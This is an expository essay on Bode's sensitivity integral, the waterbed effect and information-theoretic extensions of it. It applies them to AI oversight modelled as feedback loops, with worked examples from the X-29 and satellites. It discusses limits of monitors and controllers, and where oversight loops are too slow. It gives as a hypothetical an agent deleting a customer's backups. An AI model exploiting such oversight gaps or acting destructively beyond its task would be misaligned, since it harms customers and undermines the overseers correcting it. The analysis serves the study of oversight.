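# Conservation laws in feedback control and what they imply for overseeing AI systems

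## Feedback loops, and AI oversight described as one

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a system behave as someone wants. Its main tool is feedback, which means measuring what the system is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and acting on the difference. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots work this way, and so does the human body when it holds its temperature near 37°C.

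The theory also includes proofs of what feedback cannot do. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the best known of these limits in a 1945 book. *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press control textbook for physicists, summarises it by saying that feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies will amplify them at others. Stein (2003), the printed version of a lecture to control engineers, compared Bode's result to the conservation laws of physics, since a designer can shift the effect of disturbances between frequencies but cannot eliminate it.

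People who oversee AI systems also watch, compare and correct. If their work is a feedback loop in the engineer's sense, the proofs may apply to it, depending on the details. The example of heating a house in winter introduces the terms needed to describe those details.

### The parts of a loop

A thermostat measures the temperature of one room and compares it with the temperature the household has set. It turns the furnace on when the room falls a little below that setting and off when the room rises a little above it. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of a university textbook, uses this example to name the parts of any feedback loop. The house is the *plant*, the system being controlled. (Some engineers count the furnace as part of it.) The thermometer is the *sensor*, and the furnace is the *actuator*, the part that can change the temperature.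 The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements into corrections, and the *setpoint* is the wanted temperature. Heat leaking out to the cold air is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that pushes the plant away from the setpoint.

Two other quantities will be important later. *Delay* is the time from the start of a deviation to the moment a correction takes effect. In the house, it includes the time for the air to cool enough to trip the thermostat, for the furnace to light, and for the warm air to reach the room. *Authority* is the largest correction the controller can apply. A furnace that cannot produce more heat than the house loses on the coldest day will fail to warm the house that day, however good the thermostat is.

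A sensor responds only to the conditions where it is placed, which may differ from the conditions the system is meant to control. A thermostat near a fire turns off the heating and leaves the study cold. The Pearson chapter also repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch was dangerously hot.

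### Frequency, sensitivity and stability

Disturbances vary at different speeds. The outdoor temperature rises and falls once a day, while a busy front door lets in cold air every few minutes. *Frequency* is the number of such cycles in a given time. Mathematicians can break almost any disturbance into a sum of regular cycles, some slow and some fast.

This is most useful for a system that is *linear time-invariant*, or LTI, meaning that it responds in proportion to its inputs and by rules that do not change over time. If the input to a stable LTI system is a steady cycle, the output settles into a cycle of the same frequency, though its size and timing may differ, so an engineer can study the system one frequency at a time. A household furnace is not linear, because it is either on or off, but a heater whose output rises in proportion to the shortfall would be.

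A small deviation passes once around the loop, through the sensor, the controller, the actuator and the plant, and returns as a correction. The *loop transfer function*, L(s), gives the size and timing of that correction relative to the original deviation. The variable s is a complex number that represents both the frequency of a cycle and its rate of growth or decay. For a steady cycle, s depends only on the frequency.

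Suppose a disturbance would shift the output by d without feedback, and let y be the deviation that remains with feedback. The loop subtracts L times y, so y = d − Ly, which gives y = d/(1 + L). The factor 1/(1 + L) is the *sensitivity function*, S(s). *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) explains that feedback shrinks disturbances at frequencies where the size of S is below 1 and enlarges them where it is above 1.

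In the Pearson chapter's cruise control example, each degree of throttle adds 10 miles per hour, and a one per cent slope slows the car by 5 miles per hour if the throttle stays fixed. If a controller opens the throttle by ten degrees for every mile per hour of error, the loop gain L is 10 × 10 = 100 and the sensitivity S is 1/(1 + L) = 1/101, so the same slope slows the car by about 0.05 miles per hour.

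That sum leaves out time. A real correction arrives late, and can then add to the disturbance it was meant to reduce. If cold and mild spells alternate every hour, and heat takes an hour to reach the room, heat called for in a cold spell arrives in a mild one and makes the room too hot. At that frequency L is negative, and if it equals −0.5 then S is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the feedback doubles the disturbance. A physical loop hardly responds to very fast disturbances, so L is close to zero and S is close to 1. Designers mostly want L to be large for slow disturbances because disturbances to a plant are typically slow, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

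Designers also have to know how far to trust their description of the loop. Stein defines *available bandwidth* as the frequency up to which the real loop stays close to its design. The hardware sets this limit, and better mathematics does not raise it.

A system is *stable* if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, in the words of 

After a nudge, the deviation of a linear time-invariant (LTI) system is a sum of terms that each grow or fade roughly as exp(pt), where t is time. The values of p are the system's *poles*. According to TU Delft's *Stability of negative feedback amplifiers*, the system is stable if every pole has a negative real part, so that every term fades. An *unstable pole* is a positive p, and its deviation doubles every (ln 2)/p until something intervenes.

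A stick balanced on a fingertip has an unstable pole, p. Stein gives p as the square root of g/L for a stick with all its weight at the top, where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length. For a one-metre stick, p is about 3.1 per second, so a lean doubles in 0.22 seconds. For a ten-centimetre stick, a lean doubles in 0.07 seconds, which is why people can't balance a pencil this way.

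Feedback can stabilize an unstable plant, but it can also destabilize a stable one. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker squeals because each sound returns around the loop at least as strong as it left and in step with the original. In the formula, this happens when L reaches −1 and S has no finite value.

### Three loops around an AI system

Several research groups have already described AI oversight as a feedback loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a cybernetic control loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk against their goals, decide, and intervene. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries to examine the controller, sensors, actuators and delays one at a time.

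The plant here is the AI system together with whatever it affects, such as files, bank accounts and the people who read its output. The controller is the *overseer*, which may be a person, a monitoring program or a department with its procedures. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps, for instance by running code or sending messages. At least three loops operate around one agent, at different speeds.

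| Loop | Sensor | Actuator | What makes up the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring an agent while it works | Logs of its actions and outputs | Blocking a step, overriding an output, halting the task | Recording the step, judging it, stopping the agent |
| Responding to incidents after deployment | Complaints, audits, incident reports | New standing instructions, new safeguards on access, shutdown | Harm coming to light, diagnosis, releasing a fix |
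| Retraining or replacing the model | Test results and aggregate records of behaviour | Further training, or a different model | Collecting data, training, testing, release |

An agent told to free up disk space might start deleting a customer's backups. A monitor might halt it after the first few files. If the monitor misses the deletions, the company may not learn of them until the customer tries to restore something, perhaps a month later. It can then forbid the agent to touch backups. Retraining might make the next model less inclined to delete things it has not checked. The delay in the second loop, the company's response, includes that month because delay is measured from the first deletion, not from the complaint. Gaube and colleagues put the timescale of longer-term oversight, which uses aggregate data, at days or weeks.

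The thermostat analogy is weakest at the setpoint. A household sets 65 degrees, and the error is the difference between that number and the measured temperature. No such number describes a goal like "frees up disk space without doing anything the customer would object to". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. Such a signal is hard to get from a log file. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention as only one of four requirements for being in control. The others are the ability to set and reset goals, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts whose goals agree with the goals of the whole. On that view, a loop can work perfectly and still hold the plant to the wrong goal.

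An AI system also differs from a house in that its response to a given input can change. Engineers normally call a controller "adaptive" if it retunes itself. In AI oversight the plant adapts too, and "adaptive" means something different in each loop.

An agent's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) usually don't change while it works. But its behaviour also depends on the instructions, results and corrections that have accumulated during the task. Because of this in-context learning, a warning that worked at step ten may have a different effect at step two hundred.

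Over the weeks of incident response, a developer may also keep training the deployed model on new data, and this online training changes the weights. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that people's interactions with a system can feed its further training, so overseers can be a source of the data. A correction may then stop one action and also alter the system that produces the next.

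In the third loop, adaptation means replacing the old model version with a new one in a single step. Retraining changes the system being controlled, whereas turning up a furnace only sends more heat into the same house. What overseers learned about the old version may therefore not apply to the new one. Barrett and colleagues list both online learning and model updates among the things that can make a human controller's picture of an AI system wrong.

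### Feedback, feedforward and gating

Every correction described so far follows an observation. The lecture slides *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) call the alternative *feedforward*, which means making a plan and executing it. Demand for electricity follows a daily pattern, so a power station's boiler controller can raise more steam before the evening peak. An AI developer does something similar when pre-release tests predict a kind of misuse and the developer adds a safeguard before it occurs.

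Feedforward doesn't wait for a deviation, but it is only as good as its forecast. If the cruise control has no speedometer and the engine responds ten per cent more weakly than the designer assumed, the car runs ten per cent slow on a level road and nothing corrects it. Barrett and colleagues point out that an overseer too slow to react to an AI system may have to act on predictions, and that predictions about a complex, fast system may be poor. Forecasts are therefore likely to be least accurate for the overseers who need them most.

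*Gating* means holding an action until it is approved, as when an agent asks for permission before deleting backups. Unlike feedback, gating puts review before the effect, and unlike feedforward, it lets the reviewer see the actual proposal instead of a prediction. A slow reviewer delays the work, but the action does no damage while it waits for approval.

The common labels for human involvement do not correspond neatly to these terms. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a human "in the loop" approves each decision, which is gating. A human "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, which is feedback. A human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and so learns of individual harms late. A control engineer would count the person as part of a loop in all three cases. The usage of "human in the loop" is also unsettled. *AI Agents Push Humans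 Out of the Loop* traces the phrase to three separate traditions, in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

### Control and oversight

The words "control" and "oversight" cause more confusion than any of these. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that regulations and standards use them interchangeably. They define control as technical or operational, taking place before or during operation, and aiming to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place after operation or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people reasons to avoid them next time. They call the two together "supervision".

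Under this division, gating and hard limits built into the software are control, while reviewing last month's incidents is oversight. Live monitoring falls on the border. Manheim and Homewood call it active oversight, but say that it prevents anything only if it can trigger a control.

They also show that whether something counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Consider an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If the system is the line alone, the inspector oversees it from outside and deals with faults after they occur. If the system includes the inspector, a rejected part never leaves it, and the inspector is one of its controls. Anyone who applies a theorem from control theory has to make the same choice, because the theorem is about a particular plant and output.

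Their distinction is worth keeping because preventing a failure is different from learning from one. However, most writing on AI uses "oversight" for everything they call supervision, and in that broad sense all three loops in the table are oversight loops.

### What a theorem needs

Describing AI oversight as a feedback loop does not make any theorem apply to it. The transfer functions L(s) and S(s) exist only for systems that are linear and time-invariant, or close enough to it. According to the Cambridge University Press chapter, frequency methods suit such systems but cannot easily describe ones that are nonlinear and change over time. An agent that learns in context appears to be one of these harder cases. Manheim and Homewood add that classical results on controllability rely on a known system and sufficient feedback, neither of which an AI developer can take for granted.

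Those grounds are not enough to dismiss the mathematics. Stein grants that humans, "and most everything else in the physical world", are not linear or time-invariant, but he still uses Bode's result to explain why people cannot balance short sticks. The explanation works because engineers had spent years measuring how fast and how reliably human operators, particularly pilots, respond, so they knew roughly where the approximation held. Applying a limit to AI oversight requires either comparable measurements or a theorem with weaker assumptions. For each limit, we therefore need to check what the theorem assumes and whether an AI oversight loop meets those assumptions.

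## Bode's sensitivity integral and the waterbed effect

A designer wants the sensitivity function S to be small at every frequency. Bode's limit makes this impossible for most loops, and the designer can calculate the shortfall before choosing a controller.

### The theorem and its conditions

Engineers write frequency as ω and measure it in radians per second. A full cycle is 2π radians, so 1 rad/s is about one cycle every six seconds. For a steady cycle the variable s equals iω, where i is the square root of −1, and the loop multiplies a disturbance of that frequency by |S(iω)|. The theorem uses the natural logarithm of this factor, which is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where feedback enlarges them:

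∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L)

If L has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, so on a graph of ln|S| against frequency, the area below zero equals the area above it. Halving disturbances across a band 1 rad/s wide, for instance, requires doubling them across another band of the same width, or increasing them by ten per cent across a band about 7 rad/s wide. This is called the *waterbed effect* because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

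If L has unstable poles, the area above the line must exceed the area below it by π times their sum. Merely stabilizing such a plant therefore amplifies disturbances at some frequencies.

Zheng (2022), in *ECE 171A*, a control course at the University of California, San Diego, states the conditions. The loop must be LTI and stable once closed, and sL(s) must go to zero as s grows, which means that L must fall off faster than 1/s at high frequencies. How the controller is chosen makes no difference. Stein adds that unstable poles in the controller count towards the sum along with those of the plant.

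Bode's 1945 book covered only the stable case. According to Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin's *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (1997), Isaac Horowitz applied Bode's integral to control problems in 1963 and tried to extend it to unstable plants, but left out a term. James Freudenberg and Douglas Looze published the definitive version in 1985. Stein had heard Freudenberg present it at a conference in 1983, where, as Stein remembers it, someone in the audience remarked that it was just a version of Jensen's theorem, which mathematicians had long known. Stein thought this remark undersold the result, because it explained so much about unstable systems. He made the two integrals the core of the first Bode Lecture, which he gave in December 1989 and which was printed in 2003.

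### Why the total is fixed

The standard proof, which Seron and colleagues set out in full, uses Cauchy's theorem that if a function of a complex variable is smooth everywhere inside a closed path, its integral around that path is zero. Here the function is ln S(s), and the path runs up the imaginary axis from −iR to iR and returns through the right half of the complex plane along a semicircle of radius R.

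Suppose first that L is stable. The logarithm of S can have a singularity only where S is infinite or zero. S is never infinite in the right half-plane, because the closed loop is stable. Since S = 1/(1 + L), S is zero only at the poles of L, and a stable L has none in the right half-plane. So the integral around the whole path is zero.

On the semicircle L is tiny, so ln S = −ln(1 + L) is close to −L. The semicircle has length πR, so it contributes at most about πR|L|, which vanishes as R grows if sL(s) goes to zero. The integral along the imaginary axis must then be zero. Positive and negative frequencies contribute the same ln|S| and their phases cancel, so the integral of ln|S| over positive frequencies is also zero.

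An unstable pole p of L makes S zero and ln S infinite at p, so the integration path has to avoid p. Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang (2022), in *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems*, draw the detour as a narrow corridor from the imaginary axis to the pole, around it, and back. Going around a zero of S changes the phase of S by 2π, so ln S differs by 2πi between the two sides of the corridor. The corridor has length Re p, so the detour adds 2πi × Re p to the integral. The integral along the axis counts each frequency twice, once as positive and once as negative, and dividing by 2i gives the π × Re p in the theorem.

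Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, found a proof that needs no contours and gives a better feel for what the loop conserves. When L is a ratio of polynomials, S is a fraction whose numerator is a product of terms (s − p), one for each pole of L. Its denominator is a matching product for the poles of the closed loop. Integrating the logarithm of this fraction gives

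(π/2) × (total size of the open-loop poles' real parts − total size of the closed-loop poles' real parts).

When L falls off faster than 1/s, feedback can move the poles but cannot change their sum. In a stable loop all the real parts are negative, so the two totals are equal and the integral is zero. An unstable pole at p makes the totals differ by 2p, and multiplying by π/2 gives an integral of πp. The size of a stable pole's real part is the rate at which a deviation fades, so feedback that makes one kind of deviation fade faster must make another fade more slowly.

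Both proofs extend beyond the simplest loops. Ariaei and colleagues cover models with infinitely many unstable poles, as long as the semicircle's contribution still vanishes. Emami-Naeini and de Roover cover plants with as many inputs as outputs, where S becomes a matrix and the law applies to its determinant. A designer of such a loop can shift amplification between outputs as well as between frequencies. Seron and colleagues also treat nonlinear loops, where the law takes a different form.

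### A loop that obeys the law and one that escapes it

Take L = 8/(s + 1)², which could describe a controller with a gain of 8 acting through two lags of one second each. Then

S = (s + 1)²/(s² + 2s + 9).

For a constant disturbance, s = 0 and S = 1/9, so feedback cuts the disturbance ninefold. For a cycle of frequency ω,

|S|² = (1 + ω²)²/(ω⁴ − 14ω² + 81).

This equals 1 when 16ω² = 80, at ω = √5 (about 2.2 rad/s). The loop shrinks disturbances below that frequency and enlarges all those above it. The worst case is at ω = √11 (about 3.3 rad/s), where |S| is √3 and the loop makes disturbances 73 per cent larger. The areas below and above the zero line are both about 2.76.

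The designer might respond by turning up the gain. With L = 80/(s + 1)², the loop reduces a constant disturbance by a factor of 81 and reduces all disturbances below 6.4 rad/s. But the peak of |S| rises to √21, so a disturbance at about 9 rad/s is now more than four and a half times as large as it would be without feedback.

Now remove one of the lags, leaving L = 8/(s + 1). Then S = (s + 1)/(s + 9), and

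|S|² = (1 + ω²)/(81 + ω²),

which is below 1 at every frequency. This loop also cuts a constant disturbance ninefold, and it never amplifies anything. It escapes the theorem because sL(s) tends to 8 instead of zero. The lecture slides by Chen, in *Essentials of Control Systems*, give the corrected total for L = k/(s + 1) as −πk/2, which here is about −12.6.

A loop that falls off as 1/s can still amplify disturbances. Emami-Naeini and de Roover work through L = (s + 1)/s², whose sensitivity integral is −π/2. That loop amplifies every disturbance above 1 rad/s, by at most about 15 per cent.

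Practical mechanical systems can seldom use this exception because, as Chen points out, they usually fall off faster than 1/s. When a motor positions a load, for example, the load's inertia makes its position respond very weakly to fast changes in torque. Seron and colleagues prove that any pure delay in the loop also removes the exception, because a fall-off like 1/s is then enough to bring the integral back to its usual value. For example, the loop 8/(s + 1) with a delay of one millisecond has an integral of exactly zero. Since every overseer takes some time to notice and respond, the exception is unlikely to help in AI oversight.

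Loops that act in steps, as most software does, have even less room, because their frequencies run only from zero to half the sampling rate. Chen's version of the theorem for these sampled loops replaces the fall-off condition with a milder one, which any loop meets if it cannot respond to a measurement within the same step. Suppose a company counts incidents every Friday, tightens its safeguards enough to cut the next week's count by half of any excess, and loosens them by the same rule after a quiet week. A steady excess falls by a third. But if busy and quiet weeks alternate, each tightening takes effect in a quiet week and each loosening in a busy one, so the swings double.

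### Moving dirt

Stein suggested that Bode's integrals are conservation laws, in which the conserved quantity is the integrated logarithm of S. Control engineers had no name for this quantity, so he proposed "dirt", because it is "stuff we would rather not have around". In this analogy, a designer is a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Stein also drew a modern designer at a workstation, guiding a powerful digging machine by remote control. The machine represents the software that engineers use to compute controllers automatically. Its operator may not look at where the dirt went until someone switches the system on.

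The law would do little harm if designers could spread the dirt thinly enough. Add a fast second lag to the loop that escaped, giving

L = 8/((s + 1)(0.01s + 1)).

The new lag has a time constant of a hundredth of a second. L now falls off like 1/s², so the integral is zero and the loop must amplify about as much as it attenuates. The loop still reduces a constant disturbance by a factor of nine. The peak of |S| is only about 1.06, so disturbances above 22 rad/s grow by no more than about six per cent. The amplification is this small because it is spread over hundreds of radians per second.

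Some theorists went further and argued that Bode's integrals hardly restrict designers. Designers want to suppress disturbances over a finite band, so they can spread the resulting amplification as thinly as they like over the infinite range of frequencies that remains. Stein answered that the loop has to maintain even slight amplification. Amplifying by one per cent means holding |1 + L| at 0.99, so L must be small, with just the right magnitude and phase. In the first example above, spreading the excess of 2.76 at one per cent would take a band about 277 rad/s wide, and the loop would have to respond weakly but very precisely throughout that band.

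Physical loops do not stay precise at high frequencies. Stein's list of reasons includes dynamics missing from the model, digital implementation, limits on power, and nonlinearity. This is why available bandwidth, which Stein writes as Ωa, matters so much. Above Ωa the designer can promise only that L dies away quickly, which makes ln S close to zero. Nearly all the attenuation and nearly all the amplification must then fit between zero and Ωa:

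∫₀^Ωa ln|S(iω)| dω ≈ π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles).

The approximation turns a constraint over all frequencies into one over a finite band, so anyone who knows the unstable pole and the available bandwidth can calculate the smallest peak that S can have.

### The broomstick

A person balancing a stick on a fingertip gives the simplest case. The stick itself would allow a high bandwidth, since it is stiff and meets little air resistance. The person's eyes, brain and arm are the bottleneck. Stein takes them to be good for about 2 cycles per second, or 10 to 15 rad/s. Assume that the person does as well as possible, keeping S at the same level s_min all the way up to Ωa. The area is then Ωa × ln(s_min), and it has to equal πp, so

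s_min = exp(πp/Ωa).

With Ωa at 12.5 rad/s, the smallest possible peak is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, about 3.2 for a stick of a foot and a half, and about 12 for a ten-centimetre stick. Stein sees a dramatic increase below a foot and a half.

A peak of 12 means large wobbles and a loop close to instability. The size of S is one divided by the distance between L and −1, the value at which the loop becomes unstable. If |S| reaches 12, L has come within a twelfth of −1, and an error of eight or nine per cent in the strength or timing of the person's movements can be enough to make the stick fall. Practice might bring a person closer to s_min, but only a faster or more precise body would lower s_min itself.

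### The X-29

The same arithmetic applied to the X-29, a forward-swept-wing research aircraft that several design teams had struggled to control. It made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Its designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, where this improves efficiency. At subsonic speeds the lift acts further forward, well ahead of the centre of gravity, so raising the nose increases the force that raises it. The unstable pole there was as large as 6 rad/s, so a pitching movement would double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

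Stein then checked the hardware to find the available bandwidth. The sensors worked up to at least 120 rad/s, the airflow was predictable up to about 100, and the actuators that moved the control surfaces worked up to about 70. The flight computers could pass signals faithfully up to 30 or 40 rad/s, and Stein expected the fuselage to start bending at about 40. The lowest figures set the limit, so Ωa was about 40 rad/s.

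The pilots also needed good control of slow movements, up to a frequency Ω1 of about 3 rad/s. Stein assumed that |S| rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches s_min at Ω1, stays flat up to Ωa, and equals 1 beyond that. The flat stretch keeps the peak as low as the budget allows. The area comes in two parts:

- from 0 to Ω1: Ω1 × (ln s_min − 1)
- from Ω1 to Ωa: (Ωa − Ω1) × ln s_min

Together they must equal πp, which gives

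ln s_min = (πp + Ω1)/Ωa = (18.85 + 3)/40 ≈ 0.546,

and so s_min is about 1.73. Stein read it off a graph as roughly 1.75.

Aircraft engineers express safety as a *phase margin*, the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that would make the loop unstable. The usual military specification was 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle. A peak of s_min guarantees a margin of 2 arcsin(1/(2s_min)), which here is about 34 degrees. Stein worked out a loop with nearly this shape that engineers could build, and its margin was 35 degrees. By the same formula, guaranteeing 45 degrees would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice what the aircraft had.

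None of this analysis requires designing a controller. The teams had used automatic design tools from the start, but they learned only late, after heated arguments, that the difficulty came from the aircraft rather than from one another's work. The X-29 flew because the project obtained an exemption from the specification.

Faster hardware would not have removed the whole problem. Zheng notes that the aircraft also had a right-half-plane zero at 26 rad/s. A plant with such a zero can first move the wrong way, as a reversing car does when its centre swings away from the side the driver is steering towards. Chen shows separately that if a plant has an unstable pole at p and a zero of this kind at z, the peak of |S| is at least (z + p)/(z − p). For the X-29, this minimum is 32/20, or 1.6, at any bandwidth.

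### A factor of ten

Stein took a rule of thumb from these curves that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. The X-29 had a factor of 6.7. The broomstick formula shows why a designer would want so much bandwidth, even though it leaves out any demand for good performance at low frequencies, which would raise the peaks further.

| Available bandwidth divided by unstable pole | Shortest cycle the loop handles as designed, in doubling times | Smallest possible peak of S |
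|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 23 |

The middle column gives the rule without radians. The loop should be able to follow a complete cycle of disturbance, reliably and as designed, in slightly less time than an uncorrected deviation takes to double. If the effects of a fault in an AI system doubled every day and the oversight loop were close to LTI, the overseers would need corrections that worked predictably against cycles of about 22 hours. If they could respond predictably only to weekly cycles, the ratio would be about 1.3 and the smallest possible peak about 11.

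### How well the calculation holds up

Grauer, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, returned to the X-29 in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, using detailed models of the aircraft and its control system. Grauer computed the integral for three versions of one loop. The first had only the basic components, the second added the sensor and filters, and the third also added a *lead network*, which makes a controller react earlier to a changing signal. The curves of |S| had different peaks and widths, but the integral was 9.5872 each time, which is π times the unstable pole of 3.0517 rad/s.

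Grauer agrees with Stein that 40 rad/s was an appropriate value for the X-29's available bandwidth, but disagrees with his reasons. According to NASA's documents, the structure's first bending mode was at about 70 rad/s, and the computers were fast enough. The main bottleneck was the slow actuators, at about 20 rad/s, which alone would have limited the loop to about 25 rad/s. The lead network raised this to about 40 rad/s. So the available bandwidth depended partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as a property of the hardware alone. This weakens the claim that one can determine the limit from a parts list, but it doesn't affect the integral.

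The phase margin prediction was good. In the two most unstable conditions Grauer modelled, with poles slightly above 5 rad/s, the margins were 35.0 and 35.4 degrees. The peaks of |S|, at 2.7 and 2.0, were higher than Stein's 1.75, as one would expect of a real controller, which does not achieve the ideal flat |S|.

Grauer also tried the method on the X-59, a newer NASA aircraft designed to make a quieter sonic boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure starts to bend at about half the frequency, so its controller has little extra room. Guessing the available bandwidth from the hardware gave peaks that were too low. The peaks in the detailed models looked alarming, but the actual gain and phase margins were adequate, because a peak guarantees only minimum margins, and the real ones can be much larger. Grauer concludes that Stein's analysis gives useful insight but is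 too imprecise to set design limits.

That also seems the right way to use the calculation for AI oversight, where nobody has models as good as those of the X-59. It can show that a plan needs a much faster loop than the one available, but not that a loop with enough bandwidth on paper is safe.

### Two satellites

The waterbed effect also matters for stable plants, where the integral is zero and nothing forces the peak to be high. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy describe how engineers used the trade-off to retune NASA satellites. Designers commonly made the control loop as fast as its stability margins allowed, assuming that a faster loop points the satellite more accurately.

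Ruth and colleagues first test this assumption on a model of a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite by changing speed. They compare designs with 50, 100 and 150 per cent of a standard bandwidth. The faster designs suppress slow disturbances better, but the peak of |S| rises from 1.34 to 1.92 to 3.29. They call the frequencies where |S| exceeds 1 the "penalty region". The standard design has margins most engineers would accept, but still nearly doubles some disturbances in that region. The slowest design lets the least through when the disturbances are a mixture of slow and fast typical of satellites.

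SORCE, a satellite launched in 2003 to study the Sun's radiation, had the same problem. It determined its orientation using two star trackers, cameras that recognize stars. An early retuning had given it comfortable stability margins and the highest bandwidth compatible with them. Simulations then showed that star tracker noise was causing most of the remaining pointing error, because it fell in the penalty region. The engineers could not raise the bandwidth enough to move that region to frequencies above the noise without endangering stability, so they halved the bandwidth instead. Pointing improved, and the phase margin rose from 45 to 60 degrees. When the paper was written, the satellite had flown with the slower controller for seven years.

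NuSTAR, an X-ray telescope, was subject to strong disturbances near 0.1 cycles per second, close to the peak of |S|. A more aggressive controller would have improved performance at low frequencies but worsened the effect of these disturbances, so the telescope's designers chose the gentler one.

Ruth and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers never evaluated the integral while tuning. They looked at the curve of |S| alongside the spectrum of the disturbances, with the integral "lurking in the background" as the reason no adjustment could remove the peak without raising |S| at other frequencies. The integral fixes the total of log |S| across frequencies, but the harm depends on which disturbances occur at the frequencies where |S| is large. Satellite engineers could choose those frequencies well because they had measured or modelled the disturbances. An overseer who does not know whether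 an AI system's failures come in slow drifts or quick bursts has no such basis for the choice, and may suppress the drifts while enlarging the bursts.

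## Whether the waterbed effect extends to learning controllers and AI training

Bode's theorem assumes that both the plant and the controller are LTI. Human reviewers and monitoring programs built on neural networks are not LTI. However, control theorists have used information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to prove that even a controller that learns is subject to the waterbed effect for the most commonly studied disturbances, so it cannot suppress them at every frequency.

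People also use the waterbed as a metaphor for AI training, meaning that training a model out of one fault makes another appear. The theorems do not cover this claim, so only evidence from models can support it.

### Sensitivity without a transfer function

The formula S = 1/(1 + L) needs a loop transfer function L, which a learning controller does not have. Martins and Dahleh, in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (2005), use a ratio that an engineer can measure on any loop with steady statistics. Let d be the disturbance, and let e be the error that remains once the controller has added its correction. Each has a *power spectrum*, F(ω), which gives the strength of its fluctuations at each frequency ω. Then

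S(ω) = √(F_e(ω)/F_d(ω)).

If S is 0.5 at some frequency, the loop halves fluctuations there, whether a formula, a neural network or a committee makes the corrections. In an LTI loop, this ratio equals |S| in Bode's theorem. In other loops it can depend on the disturbance, as Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007) note in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, so the limit applies to one disturbance spectrum at a time.

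Most of these theorems count time in steps. If an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor λ at every step, λ is an *unstable eigenvalue* of the plant, the stepwise counterpart of an unstable pole p. A deviation that doubles every step has λ = 2. A *causal controller* is any rule, however complex, that uses only past and present observations. For every causal controller that stabilizes the plant, Martins and Dahleh prove that

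(1/2π) ∫ from −π to π of log₂ S(ω) dω ≥ sum of log₂|λ| over the plant's unstable eigenvalues.

The left side is the average of log₂ S over all frequencies. For a stable plant the right side is zero, so a controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Bode's theorem is an equality, while this one gives only a lower bound, so a learning controller can do worse than the classical total but not better. Martins (2006) lists a "conservation law" behind these results in the slides *An Information Theoretic Viewpoint to Performance Bounds of Feedback Systems*, although the integral does not have a fixed value for a general controller.

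### Why causality is enough

The proof compares the unpredictability of the disturbance with that of the error. The *differential entropy* h of a random quantity measures how widely its values spread. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, it is log₂(σ√(2πe)), so doubling σ adds one bit. The *entropy rate* of a signal is the entropy each new value adds, given all the earlier ones.

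*A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Iglesias and Zang, 2002) starts from Andrey Kolmogorov's 1956 result that a stable LTI filter changes the entropy rate of a signal by the average logarithm of the filter's gain. When the filter is the sensitivity function, that average is Bode's integral, so the integral equals the entropy rate of the error minus that of the disturbance. This difference still makes sense when the loop has no transfer function. Zang and Iglesias developed the nonlinear version in a 2003 journal article.

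Suppose that at step k the controller adds a correction z_k to the disturbance d_k, leaving the error e_k = d_k + z_k. The loop takes at least one step to respond, so z_k can depend only on earlier disturbances and on the plant's starting state, x₀. An onlooker who knows x₀, all the earlier disturbances and the controller's rule can calculate z_k in advance. Adding a known number to d_k shifts its distribution without narrowing it, so the onlooker is exactly as uncertain about e_k as about d_k. Someone who knows less is on average at least as uncertain about e_k. The entropy rate of the error therefore cannot be lower than that of the disturbance.

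An unstable plant raises this floor. Take the simplest one, x_{k+1} = λx_k + e_k, where x is the deviation. After k steps,

x_k = λᵏ(x₀ − x̂_k),

where x̂_k is a number that anyone can calculate from the errors so far. If the controller keeps x_k bounded while λᵏ grows, the gap between x̂_k and x₀ must shrink by a factor of about λ per step. The record of errors thus reveals x₀ ever more precisely, at log₂|λ| bits per step. A complete record of the forces on a balanced stick would, in the same way, show more and more exactly how the stick leaned at the start.

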